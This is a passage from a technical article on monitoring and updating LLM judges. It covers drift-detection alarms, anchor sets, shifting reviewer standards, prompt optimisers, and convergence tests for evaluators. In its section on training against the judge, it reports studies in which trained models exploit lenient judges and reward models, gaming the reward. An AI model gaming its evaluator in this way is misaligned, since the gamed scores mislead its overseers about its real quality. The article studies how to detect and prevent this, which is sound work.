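After 20 anchors, the evidence is about 2.7, and after 60 it is about 19. It crosses 40 after 76 anchors, since 1.05⁷⁵ is 38.8 and 1.05⁷⁶ is 40.8. If the shop has 2,000 replies a week and its judge scores one anchor for every 20 replies, the alarm sounds after 1,520 replies, or a little over five days.

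Real evidence grows less smoothly, because a single gap at the shop can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the judge used to be wrongly lenient on 10% of anchors and wrongly strict on another 10%, and is now wrongly lenient on 25% and wrongly strict on 5%. The average gap is still 0.6, but the gambler loses a quarter of the money on each wrongly strict verdict. At the average rate of growth, the money takes about 89 anchors to reach 40. A larger bet would shorten this. Li's formula divides the average past deviation from the baseline by the average squared deviation, which after enough anchors would give a bet of about 1.33. With a bet of that size, the money would reach 40 in about 51 anchors.

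### False alarms from repeated tests

An ordinary significance test on the anchors, with a threshold of *p* < 0.05, limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if the shop runs it once, at a time it chose in advance. If the shop tests a fresh sample every week and nothing changes, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²).

Testing again each time more data arrive causes the same problem, but more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh studied this in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page by showing them to different visitors. Someone who keeps testing until a result is significant is certain to get one eventually, even if the versions are identical. With 10,000 visitors, the false-alarm rate can already be more than twice the intended rate.

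*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) confirms this with 10,000 simulated tests of identical versions. The false-alarm rate for the repeated ordinary test rose towards 100%, while the rates for two methods designed for continuous monitoring stayed below 5%.

Li compared the e-process with a test on a rolling window of recent anchors, repeated at the 5% level after every new anchor. When the judge hadn't changed, this test raised false alarms in 75% of simulated streams of chatbot answers and 67% of streams of summaries. The e-process raised them in 3% of each, below the 10% its settings allowed. An older method, Page–Hinkley, also kept false alarms low, but it detected a subtle change of judge in only 8% of the chatbot streams and needed separate data to set its threshold.

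A single e-process may be slow to detect a real change after a long quiet period, because the gambler may have lost much of the stake and then need longer to reach the threshold. *E-detectors* (2022) uses the same kind of bets but controls the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. That may suit a monitor that runs for years, if the shop can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

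### When two alarms sound

The anchors don't show whether the assistant has got worse, so Li runs a second monitor on ordinary traffic. A cheap judge scores every item and a stronger one scores a sample, and an alarm sounds if quality on any topic seems to have fallen. But a judge that becomes stricter also sets off this alarm, and may do so before it sets off the anchor alarm.

Li therefore adds a guard window, which is the number of items the team waits after a traffic alarm before concluding that the product has changed. If the anchor alarm sounds first or during the window, the team concludes instead that the judge has changed.

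In the shop's example, the anchor alarm takes 1,520 replies to sound. If the traffic alarm sounds after 1,000 replies and the guard window is 300, the shop will blame its assistant at reply 1,300, before the anchor alarm has had time to sound. The shop could lengthen the window to 600, or it could have the judge score an anchor after every fifth reply, so that the anchor alarm sounds at reply 380. Because it has only 200 anchors, it could also run the judge on all of them as soon as the traffic alarm sounds and compare the verdicts with the saved ones.

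### Tests on two real changes of judge

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with the change after item 300. The items came from HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers with human ratings on five criteria. The judge scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

In the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was replaced as the judge by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria, by up to 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale. The method reported a changed judge in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items (about 100 anchors) after the change. Li's comparison of methods gives a detection rate of 97% for the same test, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The result also depends on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors, one scored after every 20 items, the method detected only four of 60 changes.

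The method never attributed the change in scores to the product in this test, but Li points out that this was partly inevitable because the traffic monitor reacts only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises scores.

In a second, harder test, the same model received a prompt telling it to reserve the top score for flawless work, and its scores fell on four of the five criteria. Li ran 60 streams in which only the judge changed and 60 in which the product also got worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of the 120 runs with a guard window of 300 items, and in 91 with a window of 50.

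For the runs with both changes, "correctly" means that the verdict is that the judge changed. The rule can give only one verdict, and a changed judge makes the traffic alarm untrustworthy. After such a verdict, the shop still has to find out whether its assistant has got worse.

Li repeated both tests on summaries with the same settings. The method detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 50 of 60 runs. It correctly attributed all 120 changes to the stricter prompt, which was easier to detect because it lowered scores more on summaries than in the earlier tests.

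### What an average gap can hide

The anchor alarm responds to the average gap, so changes that cancel out may not trigger it. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average correctness score for the chatbot answers was within 0.01 of the older judge's, but the two gave the same score to only 70% of answers. If the shop's judge starts passing ten more bad anchors and failing ten more good ones in a set of 200, the average gap stays at 0.5 while agreement falls by ten percentage points. The shop can add a second pair of running totals for the share of anchors on which the judge and the label disagree. Adding them would raise the threshold from 40 to 80.

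Li's method also pools anchors from all topics, so it is slow to detect a judge that has changed only on, say, replies about damaged goods. It can't detect changes on types of reply missing from the anchor set, and these changes can be large. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes edits that cut accuracy on the outputs the team cared about by up to 27.9%, a drop that benchmark scores didn't reveal. Anchors should therefore come from the shop's own traffic and cover its main types of reply.

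### A new baseline for every deliberate update

A learned evaluator is supposed to change when it learns from corrections. If the shop keeps the old baseline after an update, the alarm may sound simply because the update worked. Each deliberate update therefore needs a new baseline:

1. Just before the update, the shop runs the old version on all the anchors to make sure that no silent change has already taken place.
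2. It runs the new version on the same anchors and checks that agreement with the labels hasn't fallen. A baseline only records how the judge behaves, so without this check a harmful update would become the new normal.
3. It records the new version's average gap and resets the evidence to 1.

The shop should average several runs when it sets the baseline. Li's guarantee assumes the baseline is exact, which was true in the experiments because the scores were stored. If the shop's baseline is 0.01 too low, an unchanged judge will always look slightly lenient. With the error rates in the example above, this could produce a false alarm after roughly 3,700 anchors.

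Frequent resets also weaken the guarantee, since each new e-process has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the total below 5% over a year of weekly updates, the shop would have to divide *α* by 52, which raises the threshold from 40 to 2,080. If each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.05, the alarm would then take 157 anchors instead of 76. The judge scores only 100 anchors a week, at one for every 20 replies, so the evidence would not reach the threshold before the next reset. The shop would need to score anchors more often or update its judge less often.

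### Why fixed labels can't reveal a change of standard

Suppose the reviewers decide in June that every reply about damaged goods must offer collection, and the judge doesn't change. Its agreement with them on new replies falls, but its gap from the anchor labels stays the same because those labels still follow the old standard. Once the judge learns the new rule, the outdated labels make some of its correct judgments look like errors.

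Li acknowledges this limit and recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. To find out whether the standard has changed, people have to judge the same replies again. The shop could mix 100 old replies, unmarked, into the reviewers' ordinary work several weeks after they first labelled them.

Some verdicts will change even if the standard hasn't, as they did when the drug-discovery experts scored the same answers twice, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 16 of the 100 verdicts change, nine towards "not acceptable" and seven towards "acceptable", the reviewers are probably inconsistent. If 13 become stricter and three more lenient, an exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.02, which is reasonable evidence that the standard has tightened. The shop should also read the changed cases, because a new rule that makes reviewers stricter may be offset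 by another that makes them more lenient.

### New ideas and an unchanged control

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, repeated one idea across two rounds of rating to test whether a system had really improved. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10, with the rounds typically about three weeks apart. In each round, every researcher rated six ideas from an AI system and one control idea written by people. The control was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know that an idea would repeat.

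After the first round, Zhang and colleagues fitted an LLM judge to the researchers' ratings and used it to pick the AI ideas for the second round from the same pool of 100 candidates per researcher. The average rating of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, but the rating of the unchanged control rose by 0.44. Subtracting each researcher's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas leaves a difference of −0.16, so the AI ideas showed no gain relative to the control.

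This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that a researcher who has become more generous has become so equally for both kinds of idea. It also adds the noise in the control ratings to the result. The 95% interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the fitted judge may have had no effect, or a larger one than the original 0.29.

The study also does not firmly establish that the researchers' standard changed. The rise in the control rating was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), and its interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings varied so much that a single researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the researcher's opinion had changed.

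Another result, however, suggests that the researchers did not become more generous in general. On average, 2.8 of the six AI ideas also appeared in both rounds. When Zhang and colleagues left these out, the uncorrected gain on the rest was 0.57. Together with the overall gain of 0.29, this suggests that ratings of the repeated AI ideas hardly changed, whereas greater generosity should have raised them too. The calculation is rough because the overlap varied between researchers.

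The researchers' priorities seemed steadier than their scores, since the weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated controls in every round, and acknowledge that several per person would have been better than one. The shop can easily include several, because its replies take much less time to read than a research idea.

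### Conference reviewers and a frozen rater

Sometimes the original reviewers aren't available to judge old items again. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, instead used a machine rater that applied the same standard to every conference paper, whereas human reviewers could change theirs from year to year. The study covers 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 papers submitted between 2018 and 2025 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. It also uses 81,850 machine reviews of the same body of papers, all written in early 2025 by one family of models with one prompt.

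Zheng measured lexical complexity by counting the syllables in long words in each paper's abstract, leaving out the field's technical terms. For each year, the study then estimated how strongly complexity went with higher review scores, after allowing for the abstract's length and other features of its language. A change in this link has two possible sources:

change among people = change in the papers + change in the human standard

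The machine's standard stayed fixed, so any change in its link should come only from changes in the papers. Subtracting that change from the change in the human link gives the change in the human standard.

The link between complex vocabulary and people's judgments fell from 0.142 in 2018 to −0.015 in 2025, so people stopped rewarding it. The machine still did, with a link that stayed at about 0.08. To check whether all such links had weakened, Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random lists of words, and none showed a comparable decline.

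The endpoints make the decline look smoother than it was. The human figure had already fallen to 0.018 by 2020, then rose to 0.080 in 2022 before falling again. Averages over several years are more reliable. In 2018–2020, an abstract in the top tenth for complexity was associated with a score 0.075 standard deviations higher than a typical abstract's, and in 2023–2025 the difference was almost zero. Zheng suggests that reviewers discounted elaborate wording once language models made it easy to produce, but notes that a simple change of taste would look the same in the data.

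The subtraction gives the right size only if changes in the papers affect people and the machine equally. Zheng argues that the effects need only go in the same direction, but unequal effects would still distort the estimate. The machine also reviewed current versions of the papers, which authors had often revised after the human reviews. The reviewers were not the same people every year, so the study shows a change in the reviewing community, which could come from new members or from existing members changing their minds.

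The machine's overall scores had a correlation of 0.245 with the human scores, which Zheng considers close to the agreement between human reviewers. The machine was still rewarding something people had stopped caring about, but the correlation did not reveal this. A judge that learned from old corrections could become outdated in the same way.

The shop can use this design if reviewer A leaves and nobody else can reproduce A's old standard. It would freeze one version of its judge, preferably on a model it runs itself so that no supplier can update it, and apply that version to replies from every month. If reviewers fail a growing share of replies that open with an apology while the frozen judge fails them at the same rate as before, the reviewers' standard has probably changed.

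## Updating the evaluator when the task changes

Once the shop has established that its replies have changed and its judge has not, it has to decide what to do with the stored corrections that reviewers made on older replies. Some changes leave every correction valid, while others turn some corrections into bad advice.

### Which old corrections still apply

Suppose the shop starts selling furniture that customers assemble at home. The judge now has to grade replies about missing screws, which no reviewer has ever corrected. The corrections about lamps are still right for lamps, but they can mislead the judge about furniture. A rule that damaged goods must be collected might lead the judge to fail a reply that sensibly offers to post a new screw. The shop needs labels for the new replies and should measure agreement on them separately. If they make up 10% of traffic and the judge agrees with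 reviewers on 50% of them and 80% of the rest, overall agreement is still 77%.

Sometimes only the frequencies change. After a faulty update to the assistant, bad replies might rise from 5% to 20% of traffic. Every old verdict is still right, but a judge that has learned to pass doubtful replies because nearly all replies were good will now pass too many. The shop can keep all its labels and weight them to match current traffic:

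*w*(*y*) = *P*_new(*y*) / *P*_old(*y*)

Here *P*_old(*y*) is the share of verdict *y* in the labelled set, and *P*_new(*y*) is its share in a recent audit sample. If the labelled set has 5% bad replies and current traffic has 20%, each bad reply gets a weight of 4 and each good one about 0.84. This assumes the extra bad replies resemble the old ones. If the assistant has started making a new kind of mistake, the shop needs new labels as well.

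Strictly speaking, a changed criterion is a change of standard, but it often comes with a new product and requires the same update. Suppose the shop used to let customers keep damaged items worth less than £10 and raises the limit to £20. Corrections about items between £10 and £20 may now be wrong, and so may any guideline a tool extracted from them. The other stored corrections are unaffected.

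| Change | Old corrections | What the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of reply | Still right for the old kinds | Labels for the new kinds |
| More or fewer bad replies | All still right | New weights |
| A new criterion | Wrong where the criterion changes the verdict | New labels for the affected cases |

### Four decisions in each update

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, describe a system for maintaining LLM judges that divides each update into four decisions:

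1. When to update. The system can follow a schedule or wait until the judge's recent error reaches a threshold.
2. Which optimiser to use, or which sequence of them.
3. Which feedback to give the optimiser.
4. What the new prompt should be. The optimiser proposes one, or keeps the old prompt if it finds nothing better.

They tried five optimisers, including GEPA and SIMBA. A third, Rubric Synthesis, changes only the scoring rubric. A stronger model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. The system then tests these 12 and the current rubric on a small set of labelled items and keeps the one that scores best. The other two optimisers keep the instructions fixed and search for the best set of labelled examples to put in the prompt. One of these, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), uses the results so far to guess which sets are worth trying next.

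The data came from FairBotBench, a collection of 600 German and English conversations with shopping chatbots. People had scored them from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, with three scores for each item. In each run, a judge scored a stream of 500 conversation turns, and the system could learn only from turns already scored. Kleinkop and colleagues measured the average distance between the judge's score and the mean human score. They used two judges, GPT-5.4 nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4, and repeated each condition on three streams.

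No optimiser was best for both judges. Only two of the 23 configurations, both versions of Rubric Synthesis, were efficient for both, meaning no other configuration had a lower error with the same number of tokens or fewer. Using more tokens didn't always reduce the error. With Gemma, a medium-sized SIMBA search used about 18.7 million tokens and reached an error of 0.50, and a larger search used 26.3 million without improving on it.

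### When the mix of scores changes

To simulate a task change, Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly altered the mix of human scores after item 214, in three different ways. The criteria stayed the same, so every earlier label was still right. The system updated the prompt after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. On one type of stream, called Low-First, Gemma's median errors were as follows, with the comparison to a prompt that was never updated in brackets:

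| Optimiser | Just before the shift | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Synthesis, large | 0.34 (59% better) | 1.04 (11% worse) | 0.84 (16% better) | 0.59 (39% better) |
| SIMBA, medium | 0.35 (59% better) | 0.58 (31% better) | 0.52 (46% better) | 0.47 (51% better) |
| TPE, large | 0.56 (40% better) | 0.53 (40% better) | 0.57 (34% better) | 0.54 (32% better) |

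Just before the shift, the large rubric optimiser looked much better than TPE, but over the whole stream its error was 0.65 and TPE's was 0.53. A team that had compared the two only on the old mix would have chosen the one that performed worse after the change. SIMBA did well both before the shift and over the whole stream, where its error was 0.51.

GPT-5.4 nano did even worse on another type of stream. With the medium rubric optimiser, its error rose from 0.36 to 1.10, then to 1.33 after the next update, which was more than twice the error of the prompt that was never updated. It fell to 0.44 only after the last update.

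The rule for choosing feedback may explain part of this delay. By default, the optimiser learned from the items since the last update but chose between prompts using the batch before that. At item 265, it therefore chose using items 96 to 163, all from before the shift, and could easily reject a prompt that suited the new mix. At item 417, half of the batch used for choosing came from after the shift. A team that suspects a task change should include recent items in its development set.

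By the end, all 12 combinations of judge and optimiser were again better than the prompt that was never updated, but most had a smaller lead than before the shift. On the third type of stream, however, the medium rubric optimiser's lead with GPT-5.4 nano grew from 1% to 27% straight after the shift.

The rubrics had probably become specialised to the old mix. If most items deserve a similar score, a rubric that leans towards that score reduces the average error until the mix changes. Kleinkop and colleagues say their results fit this explanation but don't prove that overfitting was the cause. Testing the prompt from item 214 on fresh items from both the old and new mixes would help settle this. A specialised prompt would do well on the old mix and badly on the new one, whereas a prompt that had overfitted to particular items would do worse than expected on both.

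### Choosing a trigger

With the fixed schedule, the system waited 51 items after the shift before updating. Kleinkop and colleagues also tried updating whenever the average error over a recent window reached a threshold, after which the window had to fill again. They tested this only with GPT-5.4 nano on the Low-First streams:

| Window | Threshold | Error with GEPA | Error with Rubric Synthesis |
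|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 20 items | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 50 items | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 50 items | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Fixed schedule | – | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The small window with the low threshold did best, but it could trigger up to 25 updates in 500 items, compared with six on the schedule. Its average error stayed above the threshold of 0.4, so it was probably updating for much of the run and not only after the shift. The advantage over the schedule is also uncertain for GEPA, because the paper elsewhere gives the scheduled error as 0.55, which would make the 50-item windows hardly any better.

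Frequent updates were attractive in this experiment because the system immediately received a reliable human score for every item. In practice, feedback is usually late and incomplete, and sometimes disputed. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim the system is ready for production. Their evidence comes from one benchmark, short streams and three repetitions per condition.

A small window would often trigger needless updates for the shop. Suppose the shop updates the judge whenever agreement on the latest full window falls below 70%. If true agreement is still 80%, a window of 20 labels will trigger an update 9% of the time, and a window of 50 will do so 3% of the time. If true agreement has fallen to 60%, the small window will trigger an update 75% of the time and the large one 90%. However, at 200 random labels a week, the large window takes almost two days to fill. The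 shop could label more replies when agreement on the small window falls below 70%, and update the judge only if those labels confirm the drop.

### Recent corrections or all of them

When the optimiser runs, it can use only recent feedback or everything in the store. Recent feedback matches the current task better, but there is less of it. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) splits the error of an estimate based on the latest *r* items into two parts. In simplified form:

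error ≤ *C*/√*r* + (change over those *r* items)

The first part is noise, which shrinks as *r* grows. *C* depends on how complex the learning target is. The second part is staleness, which grows as the window reaches further back.

Suppose the shop labels 50 random replies about damaged goods each week and wants to know what share are bad. The true share is now 20% and has been rising by one point a week:

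| Weeks of labels used | Noise | Staleness | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 0 points | 5.7 points |
| 4 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 12 | 1.4 points | 5.5 points | 5.7 points |

Using only the latest week of labels is as inaccurate as using the last 12 weeks, and a window of about four weeks is best. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If the share were rising by three points a week, the best window would be two weeks, and if the share were steady, it would be best to use every label.

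The shop can choose a reasonable window without knowing how fast the share is changing. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) starts with the most recent items and compares their estimate with one from a longer window. If the two differ by less than a threshold based on the expected noise, it accepts the longer window and tries an even longer one. Otherwise it keeps the shorter window. If the last four weeks give 18% and the last eight give 17%, the shop can probably use all eight. If the last eight give 12%, it should use four.

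This reasoning applies to quantities that change over time, such as the share of bad replies. Reviewer A's correction about the cracked lamp remains valid however old it is, unless the shop has changed the criterion behind it. The shop can therefore estimate the current mix from recent labels and keep every valid correction, weighted to match that mix.

### Keeping rare old cases

A window of recent corrections also tends to lose rare cases. If a kind of reply makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 200 recent replies contains only two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. After a few updates on such samples, the judge may start to misjudge that kind of reply, and a small development set may not reveal this.

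In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem when they trained a model to write researched answers to long questions. At each training step, a language model looked at the current answers to a question and wrote new criteria for judging them. To stop the list from growing, the system deleted criteria on which every answer got the same score, then kept only the remaining criteria whose scores varied most. A separate set of initial criteria for each question stayed in place throughout training.

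Without that permanent set, the system could delete a criterion against a serious but rare mistake whenever none of the current answers made it. The shop can protect its rare cases in the same way:

1. It labels each correction with the kind of reply it concerns.
2. It reserves a few places for every kind in the data it gives the optimiser, and fills the rest with recent corrections.
3. It keeps a permanent list of rare cases that would do serious harm, such as replies that give dangerous advice about a faulty heater.
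4. It runs the regression set for every kind after each update, including kinds that didn't appear that month.

Reserving places for rare cases makes them more common in the training data than in real traffic, so the shop should use the weights described earlier when it computes an overall score. It should also archive seasonal rules when they expire, because the one about Christmas returns may apply again the following December.

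### Training the assistant against its judge

The judge itself can also cause change if the shop uses its verdicts to train the assistant, because training encourages whatever the judge passes, including its mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 90% of replies that promise a collection without arranging one. At first only 1% of replies do this, so the mistake lowers agreement by 0.9 percentage points. If training raises their share to 20%, the mistake lowers agreement by 18 points. An anchor set of old replies would not reveal the problem, because the judge would still score any given reply exactly as before.

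Reward models have the same weakness, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) builds on a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a large reward model in place of human judges. As a language model trains against a smaller reward model, its answers at first score higher with both models. Later, the smaller model's scores keep rising while the large model's scores fall. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

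LLM judges can fail in the same way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the study measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

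The judge often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, or one that covered the right topic without making the required point. Training mainly made the judge's existing mistakes more common and hardly changed their types, so a team can find many of them by studying the judge's errors before training begins.

Even with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, strong models ranked the trained model's answers above the original model's when using the criteria, but below them when judging overall quality without the criteria. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and concise, and the criteria did little to penalise those losses. In such cases, the team has to change the criteria as well as the judge. Language models, not people, made all these comparisons.

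### Refreshing the judge during training

One remedy is to pause training, have people label the current outputs, update the judge and continue. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Each round brought the judge's scores closer to the simulated labeller's, with little gain after the third. Training the judge on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round or a sample of the same size. But the simulated labeller's criteria never changed, so no old label became wrong. The result therefore supports keeping old labels only where the criteria have stayed the same.

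How the team updates the judge also matters. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to write stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan research. Each model learned from a judge based on itself, and a stronger Claude model played the part of the human expert. They measured how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores each method could achieve:

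| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric rewritten after each round | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Judge fine-tuned on new expert feedback | 80–100% | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric helped with stories, but almost all of the gain came from the first rewrite. On research plans, rewriting the rubric did no better than leaving the prompt alone. Putting the expert's graded examples in one shared prompt generally worked less well than a rubric. Ye and Benton suggest that prompt changes are less effective at correcting a judge once a model has trained against that judge.

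Fine-tuning worked much better, but even the smallest version used 3,000 expert assessments at the start and 1,500 more per round. The expert's written feedback was important, since a judge trained on scores alone became unreliable within 200 training steps. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model's feedback is probably more consistent than that of several people. A team with a few hundred corrections should therefore not expect a rewritten prompt to keep its judge reliable through repeated rounds of training.

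The new labels must also come from outside the judge. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied models that generate images and score their own work. They froze the judge, and as training changed the images, its correlation with a panel of three outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. They then updated the judge five times on its own labels. Its correlation with the panel recovered a little each time, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the last. Their remedy included sending about one image in 16 to the panel.

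Regenerating labels isn't always worth the extra running time. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes regenerating training labels while a model learned to predict its own behaviour. The model's answers had barely changed after about 250 steps, so the new labels brought no improvement and added 25–60% to the running time. Those labels weren't a judge's verdicts, but it also makes sense to check whether outputs have changed before refreshing labels for a judge, because the old labels still describe unchanged outputs.

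*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that criteria updated during training adapt only to behaviour the model has already shown. Its method instead simulates how a model might exploit the criteria and repairs them before training starts. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, ARES, which searches for cases where the trained model and the reward model both fail, and repairs the reward model first. The shop could ask reviewers to write bad replies that they expect the judge to pass.

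During training, the shop can watch the gap between the judge's verdicts and independent ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from a different family. A judge that is always slightly generous produces a steady gap, whereas a widening gap suggests exploitation. The shop would use its reviewers in place of the stronger judge:

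1. Before training, reviewers label 200 random replies blind. Suppose they pass 78% and the judge passes 80%.
2. After each short round of training, they label 200 replies from the new assistant. Suppose they now pass 77% and the judge passes 92%. The gap has grown from two points to 15, so the shop stops training.
3. Reviewers correct other replies from the same version, and the shop updates the judge with these and all the old corrections that are still valid.
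4. The shop tests the new judge on fresh replies from both the original assistant and the latest one.
5. Training resumes from the last version of the assistant before the gap widened.

A better evaluator may not undo what the assistant has already learned. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, models that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with an updated reward model. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable, but it gave up the progress from earlier rounds.

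## Deciding whether successive versions are converging

After a year of updates, the shop wants to know whether its judge still needs regular corrections. The judge has converged if, on new replies, it agrees with people who did not supply its corrections nearly as well as those people agree with each other, and continues to do so. A judge can stop changing long before it reaches that level, and figures such as the weekly number of corrections can improve for reasons other than convergence. The shop should therefore write down what would count as convergence before it looks at the results.

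### A test with fixed conditions

A, B and C supplied the corrections, so the test needs other people. Suppose D and E know the written criteria but have never corrected the judge. Each month they both label the same 400 random replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The shop then takes the judge's average agreement with D and E and subtracts the agreement between D and E. With two possible verdicts, the result is

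gap = ½ × (share of replies on which D and E disagree) − (share on which the judge disagrees with both)

When D and E disagree on a reply, the judge must match one of them, so it gains half a point. When it disagrees with both, it loses a whole point. If D and E disagree on 16% of replies and the judge disagrees with both on 10%, then D and E agree with each other on 84% and the judge agrees with each of them on 82% on average, a gap of −2 percentage points.

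The shop might require three things:

1. Over the last four audits together, the gap is no worse than −5 points, even at the lower end of its 95% interval.
2. Over the same period, the judge doesn't fall more than 10 points behind human agreement for D, for E or for any main type of reply.
3. The latest version does as well on current replies as every version the shop has adopted before.

One audit is usually too small for the first condition. A gap of −2 points on 400 replies has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so its one-sided lower confidence limit is −5.1. Pooling four audits with the same result raises the limit to −3.5. Requiring each audit to pass separately would be too strict, because a judge that truly matched people would pass four in a row less than two thirds of the time.

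The second condition stops a good average from hiding a reviewer or a kind of reply that the judge handles badly. The test by Calderon and colleagues is more lenient, since a judge can pass it by winning against only half the reviewers. Estimates for small groups are still imprecise. If 5% of replies concern furniture, four audits contain about 80 of them, and the gap measured on those replies has a standard error of about four points. The shop should treat a 10-point shortfall there as a reason to collect more labels.

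A judge may also agree with D and E more often than D and E agree with each other, which the shop can accept. But a team that wants to preserve differences of opinion can use a stricter variant of the test by Omar and colleagues, in which a judge also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin.

### Small losses that add up

The third condition is needed because a series of individually acceptable updates can produce a bad judge. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They simulated a manufacturer that keeps updating a diagnostic program. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. An approval rule with a five-point margin would allow any single step,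 but after eight steps both measures would be five points lower.

When the rule compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures consistently ended well below where they began. Comparing each version with all the previously approved ones limited the decline. Under a rule that compared each version only with the original, a program that had improved could lose its gains and still pass. This rule did worst in a second simulation, where the proposed versions alternately got better and worse.

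Feng and colleagues assumed that the patient population stayed the same. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), warns that guarantees of this kind fail when the data change. The shop can avoid part of the problem by running its best earlier versions on the latest audit replies, so that it tests all versions on the same traffic.

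### What a learning curve can predict

A learning curve plots performance against the number of training examples. The shop's chart of monthly versions isn't quite a learning curve, since the traffic, the underlying model and the reviewers' standard may all have changed between versions. To draw one, the shop rebuilds its judge from random sets of 100, 200 and 400 corrections, several times at each size, and tests every build on the same labelled replies.

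The usual formula for such a curve is a power law with an offset:

agreement = *a* − *b* × *n*^(−*c*)

Here *n* is the number of corrections, *a* is the level that agreement approaches, *b* describes how far below that level the judge starts, and *c* describes how fast agreement rises toward it. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that studies often find this formula fits well.

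A good fit doesn't make the predicted limit reliable. Under this formula, each doubling of *n* adds a fixed fraction of what the previous doubling added. Suppose agreement is 74% with 100 corrections, 77% with 200 and 79% with 400. The gains are three points and then two, so the next should be about 1.3, and the curve levels off at 83%. Small changes in the last measurement alter this completely:

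| Agreement with 400 corrections | Predicted limit |
|---|---|
| 78% | 78.5% |
| 79% | 83% |
| 80% | None |

With 400 test replies, each of these figures has a standard error of about two points, so the shop can't tell whether its judge has almost finished learning or still has much to learn.

Some curves don't follow the formula. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) collected learning curves for common classification methods on tables of data. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse at some point as the data grew or didn't show steadily diminishing returns. In 7%, the error rose towards the end and had not come back down at the largest size tested. The fitted formula's typical error was more than ten times as large on curves that got worse at some point as on the rest.

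The results varied widely by method, from 1.5% of curves for decision trees to 58% for one type of support vector machine. None of the methods was an LLM judge, so these percentages don't apply to the shop, but they do show that a curve's early shape doesn't guarantee its later shape. Yan and colleagues also cite studies in which fitted curves were often no better than the latest measured score for choosing between methods.

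The shop can still use its curve to make near-term decisions. If the last 200 corrections added about two points, another 400 will probably add no more than that. Collecting them would take four months at 100 corrections a month, and the shop can decide whether the gain is worth the work.

### Fewer changed verdicts

The judge may seem to have settled if each new version gives almost the same verdicts as the last. *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Grothendieck, 2015) analyses a stopping rule based on this idea for active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label next. After each round, the old and new models classify the same large set of unlabelled items, often 2,000. Labelling stops when Cohen's kappa between the two models' classifications has been above 0.99 three times in a row.

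They proved that if kappa between two versions exceeds *T*, their F1 scores against the true labels can differ by at most

4(1 − *T*) / *T*

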